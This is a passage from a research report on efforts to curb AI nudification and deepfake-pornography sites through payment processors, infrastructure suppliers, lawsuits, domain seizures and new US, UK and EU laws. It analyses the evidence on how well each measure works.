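After Stripe added fetish services to its banned list in 2024, it dropped Wishtender, a gift-list site used by dominatrixes, 404 Media reported. Wishtender announced a new payment partner at the same time. Wishtender was a lawful business that was open about what it did, and a nudification operator willing to lie about its business has more choices of processor.

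### What happened at Civitai

The clearest case of payment pressure changing a company's conduct involves Civitai, a model-sharing site and supplier to nudification services. Civitai also sells Buzz, a currency that users spend on generating images. It once took payments through Stripe, and it moved to Paddle in August 2024 (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024). It did not name the processor that left in 2025.

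In spring 2025, Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and restricted content showing real people because its payment processor had asked for changes, but the processor withdrew anyway. On 20 May, Civitai told users that card payments would stop in three days, and the processor then ended them a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer use a card to buy Buzz or to start or renew a membership, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* also reported.

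Civitai is well known and has a large investor, but it still expected to go weeks without card payments. Before the cut-off, it offered annual memberships so that users could pay a year in advance. It promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and to restore card payments the following month.

Within days of the announcement, Civitai banned all content depicting real people. Ding and colleagues dated this ban to April, but *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes only restrictions before the processor left and the full ban afterwards. The date matters because an April ban would have been a concession that failed to keep the processor, while a ban in late May looks more like an attempt to become acceptable to the next one.

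Payments were not the only reason for the ban. Civitai's statement also referred to increasingly strict regulation, and President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that month. The earlier restrictions are better evidence of the payment processor's influence, because Civitai adopted them to satisfy the processor. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities in July 2025, and blamed pressure from payment processors. Because two sites changed their rules within a few months, it is less likely that Civitai was a special case.

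It is much less clear that the same payment pressure would change a nudification service. Civitai could give up models of real people and still have a business, because many users come for other things. A service that undresses women in photos has nothing else to sell, so the pressure can only reduce its income or push it to other payment methods.

Civitai's processor left even though the site had changed its rules, which also makes this pressure harder to use deliberately, because a company has less reason to comply if it expects to lose its account anyway. Processors would probably get more cooperation if they stated exactly what a site must remove and kept the account open if it complied.

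### Has anyone measured the effect of losing cards?

No published study appears to have compared a nudification service's revenue or visits before and after it lost card payments. The closest evidence is that five of 20 sites accepted only cryptocurrency in 2024, but that sample includes only sites that were still online. Gibson and colleagues originally found 24 sites, but four were offline by the time they collected their data, and nobody knows whether payment trouble closed any of them.

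Visits would be a weak measure of lost sales even if someone had tracked them, because people may keep coming for the free images. Researchers could learn more from how operators respond when they can no longer take cards. An operator that offers larger cryptocurrency discounts, adds new dealers or suddenly switches to Stars is probably losing sales, while one that carries on at the same prices probably isn't.

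The payment companies already hold better data. When PayPal closes a front account, it knows the date and how much the account was taking each week. It could look for other accounts that began receiving similar payments from the same customers. If half the customers reappeared within a month, the closure would have stopped or delayed PayPal payments from the other half. Some of that half would have switched to cryptocurrency, so their share would be an upper limit on the sales lost, but still a firmer estimate than any now available.

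## Who keeps the sites online, and what happens when a provider withdraws?

A nudification website needs a domain name, web hosting and several other technical services, most of which an operator can buy online in minutes. Some of the companies selling these services could take a site offline within a day. How long it stays offline depends on how quickly the operator finds another supplier and how much the site loses in the move.

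### What each supplier does

A nudification site needs a registrar, a host, name servers and a security certificate. Most also use a CDN, and many add a sign-in button.

If the registrar suspends the domain name, the address stops working everywhere, usually within a day or two. The operator still has the files, customer accounts and AI model, and can buy another name for about $10 and connect it to the same server within an hour. Keeping the audience is harder, because bookmarks, search listings and affiliates' links all lead to the old address. Operators lose fewer customers if they have another way to contact them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Telegram channels, bots or affiliate groups on a clear majority of the 28 busy sites it studied by hand, and operators could use these to announce a new address.

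Name servers translate a domain name into the numerical address of a computer. If the company running them withdraws, browsers can't find the site, but the operator still owns the name. The operator can switch to new name servers through the registrar, which often provides them free, and most visitors can reach the site again within a day or two.

A site that loses its content delivery network (CDN) may go offline until the operator connects the domain directly to the host or to another CDN, which takes minutes or hours. Without a CDN, the site is easier to attack and its host is no longer hidden. Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that lost Cloudflare's services in 2022, was still online years later, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology.

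If the host closes an operator's account, the site goes offline until the operator uploads a copy elsewhere. A nudification service can do this quickly because its website is mostly code and its AI model may run on another company's computers. An image site may have to move tens of thousands of pictures and videos, which is impossible if the only copy was on the old host's computers.

A security certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right domain and encrypt the connection. Without one, visitors see a warning that would probably deter many of them from entering a card number. But several issuers provide certificates for free, using an automatic check that the applicant controls the domain and without reviewing the site's content. An operator dropped by one issuer can get a certificate from another in minutes.

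To add a sign-in button, a site's operator has to register as a developer with the company that provides it, such as Google, Apple or Discord. That company can switch off the button without the operator's cooperation. The site stays up, but customers who signed in with it can't reach their paid credits until the operator offers another way in. Google normally gives the operator customers' email addresses, so the operator can send them a link to set a password. Apple lets people hide their address behind a forwarding one, so the operator may be unable to contact some of them.

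### How few companies supply the sites

Lakatos and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue both looked up the suppliers of nudification services. In *The Backbone of Abuse*, published in September 2026, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale did the same for sites that host finished images. They started with 400 web addresses and found 88 sites hosting synthetic NCII, according to Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026). Of those, 38 were dedicated to it, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), which also gives the study's counts for each kind of supplier.

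| Supplier | Lakatos: 85 nudification sites, 2025 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue: 181 nudification sites, 2026 | Morgan and colleagues: 38 dedicated image sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | No figure | Namecheap, 36% | Namecheap, 13 sites (34%) |
| Name servers | No figure | No figure | Cloudflare, 34 of 39 identifications |
| CDN or host | Amazon or Cloudflare, 62 sites (73%) | Cloudflare, 58%; Vercel, 16% | Cloudflare, 34 of 54 CDN identifications |
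| Certificate | No figure | Google, 58%; Let's Encrypt, 31% | Google, 31 sites (82%) |
| Sign-in button | Google, 53 sites (62%) | No figure | No figure |

Some of the image-site figures count supplier identifications instead of sites, because one site can use several suppliers of the same kind. If Morgan and colleagues counted Cloudflare once per site, its CDN served 34 of the 38 image sites (89 percent), a much larger share than among nudification services, possibly because image sites deliver large archives to many viewers and so gain more from a CDN.

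The researchers also recorded Cloudflare as the host in 33 of 43 hosting identifications, which probably overstates how often it stored the pictures. Looking up a site behind a CDN leads to the CDN's computers, so an analysis tool can easily list the CDN company as the host. Cloudflare also sells hosting, so some of the 33 may be correct, but many of the sites probably have another host that outsiders can't identify.

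Google issues a large share of the sites' certificates, but many of the operators may never have dealt with it directly, because Cloudflare obtains certificates automatically for its customers, often from Google. Cloudflare's own large share doesn't suggest that it seeks out abusive customers, since it is popular with lawful sites too.

Cloudflare served 104 of the Institute's 181 sites, and Vercel, which hosts and delivers web applications, served 28. The other 49 used neither. Cloudflare's share doesn't make it a chokepoint, because operators can replace it. If it dropped all 104 sites at once, many would probably go offline for hours or days while their operators found another CDN or connected visitors directly to the host. Victims and regulators could then identify more of the hosts and complain to them. That might do more lasting damage than the interruption, but only if the hosts acted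 on the complaints.

### Spare domains and shared operators

An operator with several sites can lose one and send its customers to another. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found its 12 clusters of related domains by comparing the small icons that sites show in a browser tab. It found more links through shared server addresses, support emails and terms of service. One site's pricing page redirected customers to another site. Extra sites can also bring in new customers. Another operator ran two sites with similar names and promoted them through three X accounts, each aimed at people of a different gender or sexual orientation.

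Bellingcat found similar connections in Google's saved copies of old web pages. At least three Clothoff sites had once named the company listed on the Undress and Nudify sites, although the three brands had seemed to belong to different companies.

Some of the Institute's evidence for shared operators is weak. Ten domains had the same Vercel address, but Vercel puts many unrelated customers at one address. Matching icons could just mean that two operators bought access to the same ready-made service. A shared support email or a redirected pricing page is harder to explain without a shared operator.

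Registrars can see more about who owns a domain than outside researchers can. Public registration records hid the owner's identity for 144 of the 181 domains, as they do for many lawful sites, but the registrar knows which account paid for each name. Namecheap registered 65 of the domains. After a complaint about one, it could check the same account for others and suspend them together. An operator could avoid this by spreading domains across several registrars and identities, but that takes more work. None of these studies measured how often registrars check for related domains.

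### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum, and mainly hosted fake pornography of celebrities. On 5 May 2025, the site posted a notice on its homepage that it was closing because it had lost a supplier and data, and that it would not relaunch, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). Nobody has publicly identified the supplier or explained why it withdrew, and 404 Media's reporters did not know either, according to *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

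The supplier was probably a host or a storage company. The notice appeared at the site's own address and warned that the domain would eventually expire, so the operators still had the name and somewhere to display a page. A registrar or CDN wouldn't normally hold the only copy of a site's files, and the operators apparently had no usable backup.

The site's operators may also have had other reasons to stop. In January, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that it had identified the person behind the site, and the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week before the closure. An image site with a good backup and an unidentified owner might have survived the same loss.

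The best evidence on where the site's users went comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They tracked weekly posts on 4chan and two other large forums, which they did not name, from November 2024 to September 2025. For each section with synthetic NCII, they combined data from other pornographic sections of the same forum to estimate how many posts it would have had without the House vote and the closure. They then compared this estimate with the actual number of posts after those events.

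| Forum section | Average difference from the estimate (posts per week) |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 |
| Forum A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 |

Neither of the last two differences was statistically distinguishable from no change. The 4chan result is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because there were only nine sections to compare it with and a result that extreme could occur by chance one time in ten.

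Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. Their figures are good evidence that posting of synthetic NCII did not fall on these forums, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there. The researchers did not follow individual users, and the increase is too large for relocation alone to explain. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Forum A alone gained more than five times that. Some of the difference could come from people reposting videos they had saved from MrDeepfakes.

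The timing and subject matter also point to other causes. Forum A is the most similar to MrDeepfakes because its deepfake section allows only well-known people, but its posts began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. On 4chan, 86 percent of 1,000 sampled opening posts were requests for synthetic NCII, mostly of private individuals such as wives, classmates and coworkers. People who looked for celebrity videos on MrDeepfakes wouldn't obviously start requesting fake nudes of coworkers. AI tools were also improving that year, which could have increased posting in these sections more than in the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

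The study also leaves out people who view images without posting, who are probably most of an image site's visitors. Nobody appears to have measured where these viewers went after the closure. Some may have stopped looking, so the closure could have reduced the number of people seeing the images even while posting continued elsewhere.

In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) argues that deepfake production became less visible after MrDeepfakes and other large image sites went offline. While checking whether 5,872 members of European parliaments appeared in deepfake pornography, Shultz also found pages the study calls "gateways", which show a politician's biography and ordinary photos beside links to nudification apps. A gateway has no archive of fake nudes for a host to delete, because visitors make the images themselves.

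Search listings can also outlast a site. US authorities seized several image sites' domains in 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026; Bradbury, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, 2026). More than a month after one seizure, Shultz could still find 47 of the domain's pages through Google. The links no longer led to the images, but searchers could still see from them who had been depicted in deepfakes.

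### What happened to the sign-in buttons

In August 2024, WIRED found Google's sign-in button on 16 nudification sites, Discord's on 13 of them and Apple's on six (9to5Mac, 2024). After WIRED asked about this, Discord and Apple closed developer accounts connected to the sites. Google said it acts when developers break its rules.

A year later, Google's button was about as common as before. Gibson and colleagues found it on 12 of 20 sites (60 percent) in July 2024, and Lakatos found it on 53 of 85 (62 percent) in 2025. The samples differ, so Google may have removed the button from some sites while others added it, but Google evidently did not stop nudification services from using it. The evidence on Apple and Discord is thinner because Lakatos's published figures cover only Google.

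Even if Google withdrew its sign-in button from every nudification site, this would probably stop few people from using one, although some might hesitate to give their email address to an unknown company. Nobody seems to have compared how many people open accounts before and after a site loses the button. Google would lose almost nothing by withdrawing it, though, so even a small reduction in use could justify doing so.

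### Should infrastructure companies judge content?

Cloudflare has long argued that companies like it should not decide what people may publish. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in 2013 that "a website is speech. It is not a bomb", in a post quoted by Hacking But Legal, a newsletter critical of the company. In 2022 Cloudflare compared itself to a phone company, which doesn't cut off customers for saying offensive things, but days later it dropped Kiwi Farms (Fortune, 2022). Cloudflare also argues that the material sits on someone else's computers and only travels through its network, which the ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, calls a "pass-through" defence.

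CDNs have good reasons to be cautious about dropping sites. A CDN can't delete one picture from a customer's site, so it has to drop the whole site or do nothing. This is a small problem for the 38 image sites in *The Backbone of Abuse* that were dedicated to synthetic NCII, but dropping the other 50 could take lawful material offline too. Dropping a site also leaves the pictures on the host's servers. Once a company shows that it will remove sites it considers harmful, governments may ask it to remove their critics' sites.

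Morgan, Farid and Nightingale reply that the companies have already decided which uses to prohibit. Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton, which provides email to some of the sites, all forbid illegal use of their services, and publishing synthetic NCII is a federal crime in the United States. Enforcing these terms wouldn't require a new policy on speech. Morgan told 404 Media that providers should "cut the distribution supply".

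In the United States, their argument fits image sites better than nudification services, because the federal crime is publishing an image or threatening to, not making one for a customer. It applies more strongly to nudification services in Britain, where supplying the tools is now a crime, and in the European Union, whose ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis found that leading nudification sites were still using Cloudflare and Google at that point.

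Cloudflare does act on some content. Its transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material, but no voluntary domain terminations, according to Novaknown. Sexual images of children are an easier case because consent could never make them acceptable, whereas Cloudflare can't tell from a picture whether an adult agreed to it. But when a site openly advertises fake nudes of celebrities, there is little doubt that the celebrities didn't agree. The pass-through defence also doesn't cover Cloudflare's registrar business, which registered about 12 percent of the nudification domains in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey.

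Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not respond when Cole asked about the 2026 study. WordPress objected that it makes open-source software, which anyone can install on a site that WordPress doesn't host or control. The objection is fair, and the software is as hard to withdraw as an open-weight model. Farid pointed out that WordPress.com, a related business, does host sites. But the study's published counts don't show how many of the image sites, if any, WordPress.com hosted.

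Google said it could not investigate without the sites' addresses. It also said that its advertising rules prohibit making money from non-consensual explicit content, and that it blocks ads on sites that break those rules. Google accounted for 20 of the 40 advertising identifications that Morgan and colleagues had made on the dedicated sites. An advertising company's code on a site doesn't prove that the company was still paying the site, so Google would need the addresses to check. But Google already lowers the search ranking of sites from which it has removed many fake explicit images, so it must know many of those sites. It could check them for its advertising services without waiting for the researchers' list.

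Even companies that are willing to act can be slow if a complaint reaches the wrong one. The Technology Coalition's industry guide *Understanding internet infrastructure in OCSEA response* warns of delays when someone asks a supplier to do something outside its technical or contractual control. When one company acts alone, the abuse also tends to move elsewhere, according to dotmagazine (2026). It reports that around 50 organisations met in February 2025 to begin coordinating through a new Internet Infrastructure Forum. Coordination could matter most for image sites, because if the CDN drops a site first, the operator has time to copy the archive before the host acts.

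## Have lawsuits, bans and blocking reduced access?

Governments have sued the operators of nudification services, seized domains, and made it a crime to use or supply the tools. These actions have closed some leading sites and made others unavailable in some places, but no published study shows that fewer people use nudification services as a result. Few laws let a regulator order payment, hosting or search companies to drop a service, although those companies are usually much easier to find than the operator.

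| Law | Whom it binds | What it does | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | People who publish images, and platforms | Makes publishing NCII a crime, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2025 for the crime, May 2026 for removal |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Users | Makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one | February 2026 |
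| Crime and Policing Act 2026 (UK) | Operators, users and platforms | Makes it a crime to supply nudification tools, and requires removal of reported images within 48 hours | Passed April 2026 |
| AI Act amendment (EU) | Operators and professional users | Bans AI systems that make NCII | December 2026 |
| Online Safety Act 2023 (UK) | Platforms, search engines and pornography sites, and their suppliers by court order | Requires companies to limit illegal content and keep children away from pornography | Main duties from 2025 |

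### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the world's most-visited nudification websites. The sites drew 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Chiu relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge porn and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors seek penalties and court orders against businesses that break other laws.

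San Francisco didn't know who owned some of the sites when it sued. It identified more of the owners in an amended complaint in March 2025, and the case eventually covered 22 sites. By June 2025, ten leading sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Pena's *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* (2025) described all ten as shut down, but the city has not published how many closed completely. A site that only blocks Californians keeps the rest of its audience, and Californians can get around the block with a VPN.

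The court approved the city's first judgment on 30 May 2025, three days before Chiu announced that ten sites were down. Court rulings therefore can't explain most of the closures. Some operators may have left because they feared being identified. The city also said that some registries (the companies that run domain endings such as .com) and registrars were willing to help take sites down, so part of the lawsuit's success came from companies that were not defendants.

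Progress then slowed. In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that 11 of the sites the city originally targeted were down, at least in California. The city had served eight defendants, and two of those had settled. It expected default judgments, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more: Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. It was still trying to serve another defendant, Gaofan Xu.

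One of the settling defendants, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never again operate a website that makes non-consensual deepfake pornography. The city alleged that Briver had run two such sites. If each earned the average for a site in Indicator's 2025 revenue estimate, the two together took in between $48,000 and $340,000 a month, so the penalty equaled between nine days and two months of sales. The permanent ban probably matters more than the money, because if Briver breaks it, the city can seek punishment without proving its whole case again.

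Default judgments are harder to enforce. Defirex and CodeBionic Labs both have an Estonian company suffix in their names, and collecting a Californian penalty in Estonia would take further legal work. The city could still show a judgment to a registrar or payment company that wants proof before closing an account. Defaults also leave a free speech question open. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warned the case could lead to broader First Amendment challenges. A defendant who never appears in court can't raise that argument, so the next city to sue may have to fight over it from the beginning.

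The leading sites still drew many visitors after the lawsuit. The 16 sites originally sued averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and about ten leading sites had more than 38 million in October 2026. The two groups of sites are too different for these figures to show growth, and the later total might have been higher without the lawsuit. Nobody has published a comparison of traffic to the sued sites and to similar sites that the city did not sue.

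### Services that withdrew from one country

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got a British company to withdraw three nudification services from Australia without going to court. In September 2025 it formally warned the company, whose services students had used to make fake nudes of their classmates, and in November it announced the withdrawal. Australians had been making about 100,000 visits a month to the three services.

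The company gave up very little revenue by leaving Australia. If 1 percent of those visits ended in a $15 purchase, it earned $15,000 a month there and risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. The threat of a large fine works best on a company with a known address and a small local audience. eSafety's announcement shows that three services became harder to reach from Australia, but not how many of their customers stopped making fake nudes rather than switching to another site.

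Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check the ages of visitors to its nudification site, and the site blocked British visitors. Itai Tech was already a defendant in San Francisco. The Online Safety Act requires age checks on sites that show or generate pornography, but a site could have met this requirement and continued to generate fake nudes of women for adult users.

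The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later checked its list of 181 sites and found that 163 appeared to be accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026. Only two of those had measures to verify that users were adults. At most 18 sites, or 10 percent, had blocked British visitors, and the true number is probably lower because some of the 18 may have been offline everywhere. In the Institute's automated survey a few weeks earlier, 27 of the 181 had been unreachable or had resisted the scan. The list also includes general photo editors, which may not have to check ages. Even so, one fine clearly did not lead the rest of the industry to comply or leave.

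### Domain seizures

Prosecutors can act against a site even when they can't find its owner. In a domain seizure, a judge orders the registrar or registry to hand over control of the site's domain name, and visitors then see a government notice instead of the site. American courts can seize the domains of many foreign sites because a US company runs the .com registry.

In June 2026, federal authorities used the TAKE IT DOWN Act to seize two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. France and Italy helped, and the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* credits the Budapest Convention, a treaty that commits countries to cooperate on cybercrime.

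Three months later, on 14 September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 domains that sold deepfake videos, mostly of celebrities. The sites had used the likenesses of about 1,200 people, according to his office's *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reported that the seizure began with a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself. Prosecutors relied on a state law against publishing intimate images, which carries at most a year in jail, and had not charged anyone. Bragg acknowledged that many more sites were still operating.

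Neither office has published figures on what the sites' visitors did next. The Manhattan office said it would watch for the sites returning under different domains. A seizure takes the domain name but may leave the site's files untouched, and an operator who has a backup and has not been charged can start again at another address.

Search listings that remain after a website is seized are a problem for victims. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all of them women. For 26 members, they found search records of pages on domains that had already been taken down. They recommend that search engines remove every result for a domain as soon as authorities seize it. This would be easy, because the search engine wouldn't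 have to judge individual pages.

Both seizures targeted sites that published finished images. The same study connected 22 members to gateway pages, which link to nudification tools but publish no fake images themselves. A law against publishing such images is of little use to prosecutors against these pages.

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't reach the tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), including synthetic ones. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced the arrest of two men for publishing AI deepfake pornography. The Act also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

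The Act rarely applies to nudification services because they send each image to one customer instead of publishing it. Even if a victim learns which service made the picture, a removal request would not stop the service from making another. The Act may still discourage some customers by making it riskier to post the result, but a man who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it on his phone has not published anything.

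Since 6 February 2026, British law has made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the image is never shared, or to ask someone else to create one. The law is hard to enforce because police will rarely learn about an image that stays on a phone, and the service that made it has no reason to tell them. The operator's payment records could identify thousands of customers, but police would first have to obtain them, probably from a foreign company. No published study has tested whether the new law has deterred anyone. A study could compare British visits to nudification sites before and after February with visits from countries where the law didn't change, although some British users might have started using a VPN.

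### Bans on supplying the tools

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply a nudification tool. Police no longer need a particular victim or picture to show that the business is illegal. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought it too early to judge the Act's effect. An operator abroad can ignore British police more easily than a British company can, so the Act may first affect companies that advertise or sell the tools in Britain.

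The California law behind Chiu's July 2026 letters to Apple and Google also applies to suppliers. The letters were demands and did not lead directly to a court ruling on how much help violates the law.

The European Union's ban is the broadest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It forbids companies from offering an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It also forbids anyone from using a system for that purpose, but the AI Act generally doesn't apply to people using AI for purely personal reasons. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary customer who undresses a photo of a classmate, which leaves his case to national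 criminal law.

The ban would be unworkable if it covered every image editor that someone could misuse, so it has an exception for adequate safeguards. The wording, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, depends on what the system is for:

- A system whose intended purpose is to make these images without consent is illegal, whatever filters it has.
- A system made for something else is illegal only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them and to correct misuse it learns about.

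The regulation's introduction lists measures that might count towards the exception, including training the model to refuse, filtering requests, checking finished images for nudity and detecting repeated abuse. The measures have to match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A company can't claim the exception simply by forbidding nudification in its terms of service.

The face-swap apps tested by Daffalla and colleagues show how the EU ban might apply. The 109 apps that completed every swap produced nudity reproducibly, and the 30 that refused every picture are good evidence that a safeguard was available. Many of the 109 would probably be illegal in the EU today if they had not changed. But an app that refuses to produce nudity and still puts a woman in a bikini would generally be legal, because the ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that hide the intimate parts.

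A service built for undressing can rely only on consent. The introduction says that such a system should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. On that reading, a box ticked by the customer isn't enough, because it records only the customer's claim that the person consented. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is still working out the details. Its consultation on draft guidelines for the ban runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

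### Who will enforce the EU ban

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, however, the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two amounts. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million a year would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which is less than a month's sales. That may not deter an operator, and authorities still have to find one they can force to pay.

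The Commission's AI Office supervises some of the largest companies' systems, including AI built into the biggest online platforms, which probably covers Grok on X. Most nudification sites are small businesses using someone else's model, and national authorities supervise those. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

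The EU ban is also harder to enforce against sites based elsewhere. Of ten leading sites that researchers examined as the ban began, eight operated from outside the EU and two were registered in the EU or connected to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of WIRED's coverage. The two with European links are the obvious first targets. If authorities can't close those within a few months, the ban is unlikely to do much about the others.

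### The first-day audit

Mantzarlis and Shultz tested the ten most-visited nudification sites for Indicator on the day the ban started. Nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. None of the ten sites rejected the researchers' AI-generated picture of a woman because of its content. Eight began undressing the woman without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main response to the law appeared to be checkboxes and warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent.

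The first-day audit shows that most operators had not withdrawn before the ban took effect. Some companies leave a market before a new law starts because they fear the penalty, but that threat was evidently not enough to make these operators leave. The audit can't show what enforcement will do, since no authority had had time to investigate, issue an order or impose a fine. It is also unclear whether the tenth site left because of the ban or was unavailable for some other reason.

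The test picture also limits what the audit can prove. The ban protects identifiable people, and the woman in the picture was not identifiable, so undressing her was not itself a violation. A site could have a safeguard that works only on real people. None of the sites showed any sign of one, but the researchers could not rule it out without uploading a real person's photo. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos or legally protecting researchers who test the sites with pictures that real people have donated for the purpose. The second option would be cheaper and would let outsiders repeat the test as often as they liked.

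At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban applies to the site that offers the undressing service, even if it didn't build the model. It is less clear whether the ban applies to Alibaba, because that depends on whether the model produces such images without significant modification and on what safeguards Alibaba could reasonably add to a model that anyone can download. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

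The audit will be more valuable as a baseline. About a sixth of the ten sites' visits came from the EU in October 2026. If the researchers check the same sites every month, they can see whether European visits fall while visits from elsewhere stay level. A fall would suggest that enforcement was working, unless visits from countries with many VPN servers rose by a similar amount.

### Which suppliers can a regulator order to withdraw?

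Britain's Online Safety Act gives the clearest power over intermediaries, through what Ofcom calls business disruption measures. If a site keeps breaking its duties under the Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order companies that support the site, such as payment, advertising and search services, to stop doing so. If that would not be enough, Ofcom can ask for an order requiring internet providers or app stores to block access.

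These orders could hurt a nudification site much more than a £50,000 fine, because they don't depend on the operator's cooperation. But Ofcom does not appear to have used them against any nudification service. It would have to prove in court that the site breached the Online Safety Act, and for many of these sites the breach would be a missing age check. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue is also unsure whether the orders could reach all the companies that help the services make money, particularly cryptocurrency firms. A court might order PayPal to close an account but have no practical way to stop a payment through an unknown foreign intermediary.

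The Act's ordinary duties apply to some suppliers without a court order. Search engines have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content in their results. The Institute points out that nudification tools were still easy to find through search engines in 2026, although these duties had applied since mid-2025. App stores don't have to make the same assessments, and the Institute wants the British government to change this. It also complains that Ofcom publishes too little about its investigations of smaller sites for outsiders to know which ones it is pursuing.

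The EU ban places duties on the companies that make or use AI systems, but not on their banks or hosts. Under the EU's general rules on unsafe products, national authorities can also order online companies to restrict access to a website when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else has worked. The ban is only days old, and no authority appears to have used that power to enforce it. The Commission has so far pressed Apple, Google and Meta to explain what they are doing about the tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

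Shultz and colleagues propose requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and registrars to check whom they serve, and making them liable for failing to prevent abuse, as British companies already are for failing to prevent bribery. These suppliers would no longer benefit from not knowing what a customer sells. However, cautious companies would also have a reason to drop lawful adult businesses, which are easier to identify than a nudification service posing as a repair shop.

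American authorities have relied on voluntary help and domain seizures. A seizure binds the registrar or registry, but so far prosecutors have used it against sites that publish images, where the crime is clear. Nobody seems to have tried to seize the domain of a leading nudification service, which would probably recover faster than an image site.

Each of these powers also applies only within its own jurisdiction. An operator facing a British order to cut off its card payments can block British visitors and argue that the order is no longer needed. If the court agrees, the operator loses its British customers but keeps taking card payments from everyone else.

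## What worked against revenge-porn sites, and at what cost to lawful pornography?

Revenge-porn sites publish intimate pictures without the consent of the people in them. The first well-known ones opened in the United States in 2010 and 2011. Victims and officials tried to stop them with several of the measures that campaigners now propose for nudification services. Card companies later put much heavier pressure on Pornhub, a large site that hosted lawful pornography alongside NCII, and performers who had broken no rules also lost income.

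### How the first sites made money

The sites invited visitors to submit nude pictures, often of a former partner, and published them with the person's name, town and social media links. Some sold advertising, and several also charged the people in the pictures to have them removed.

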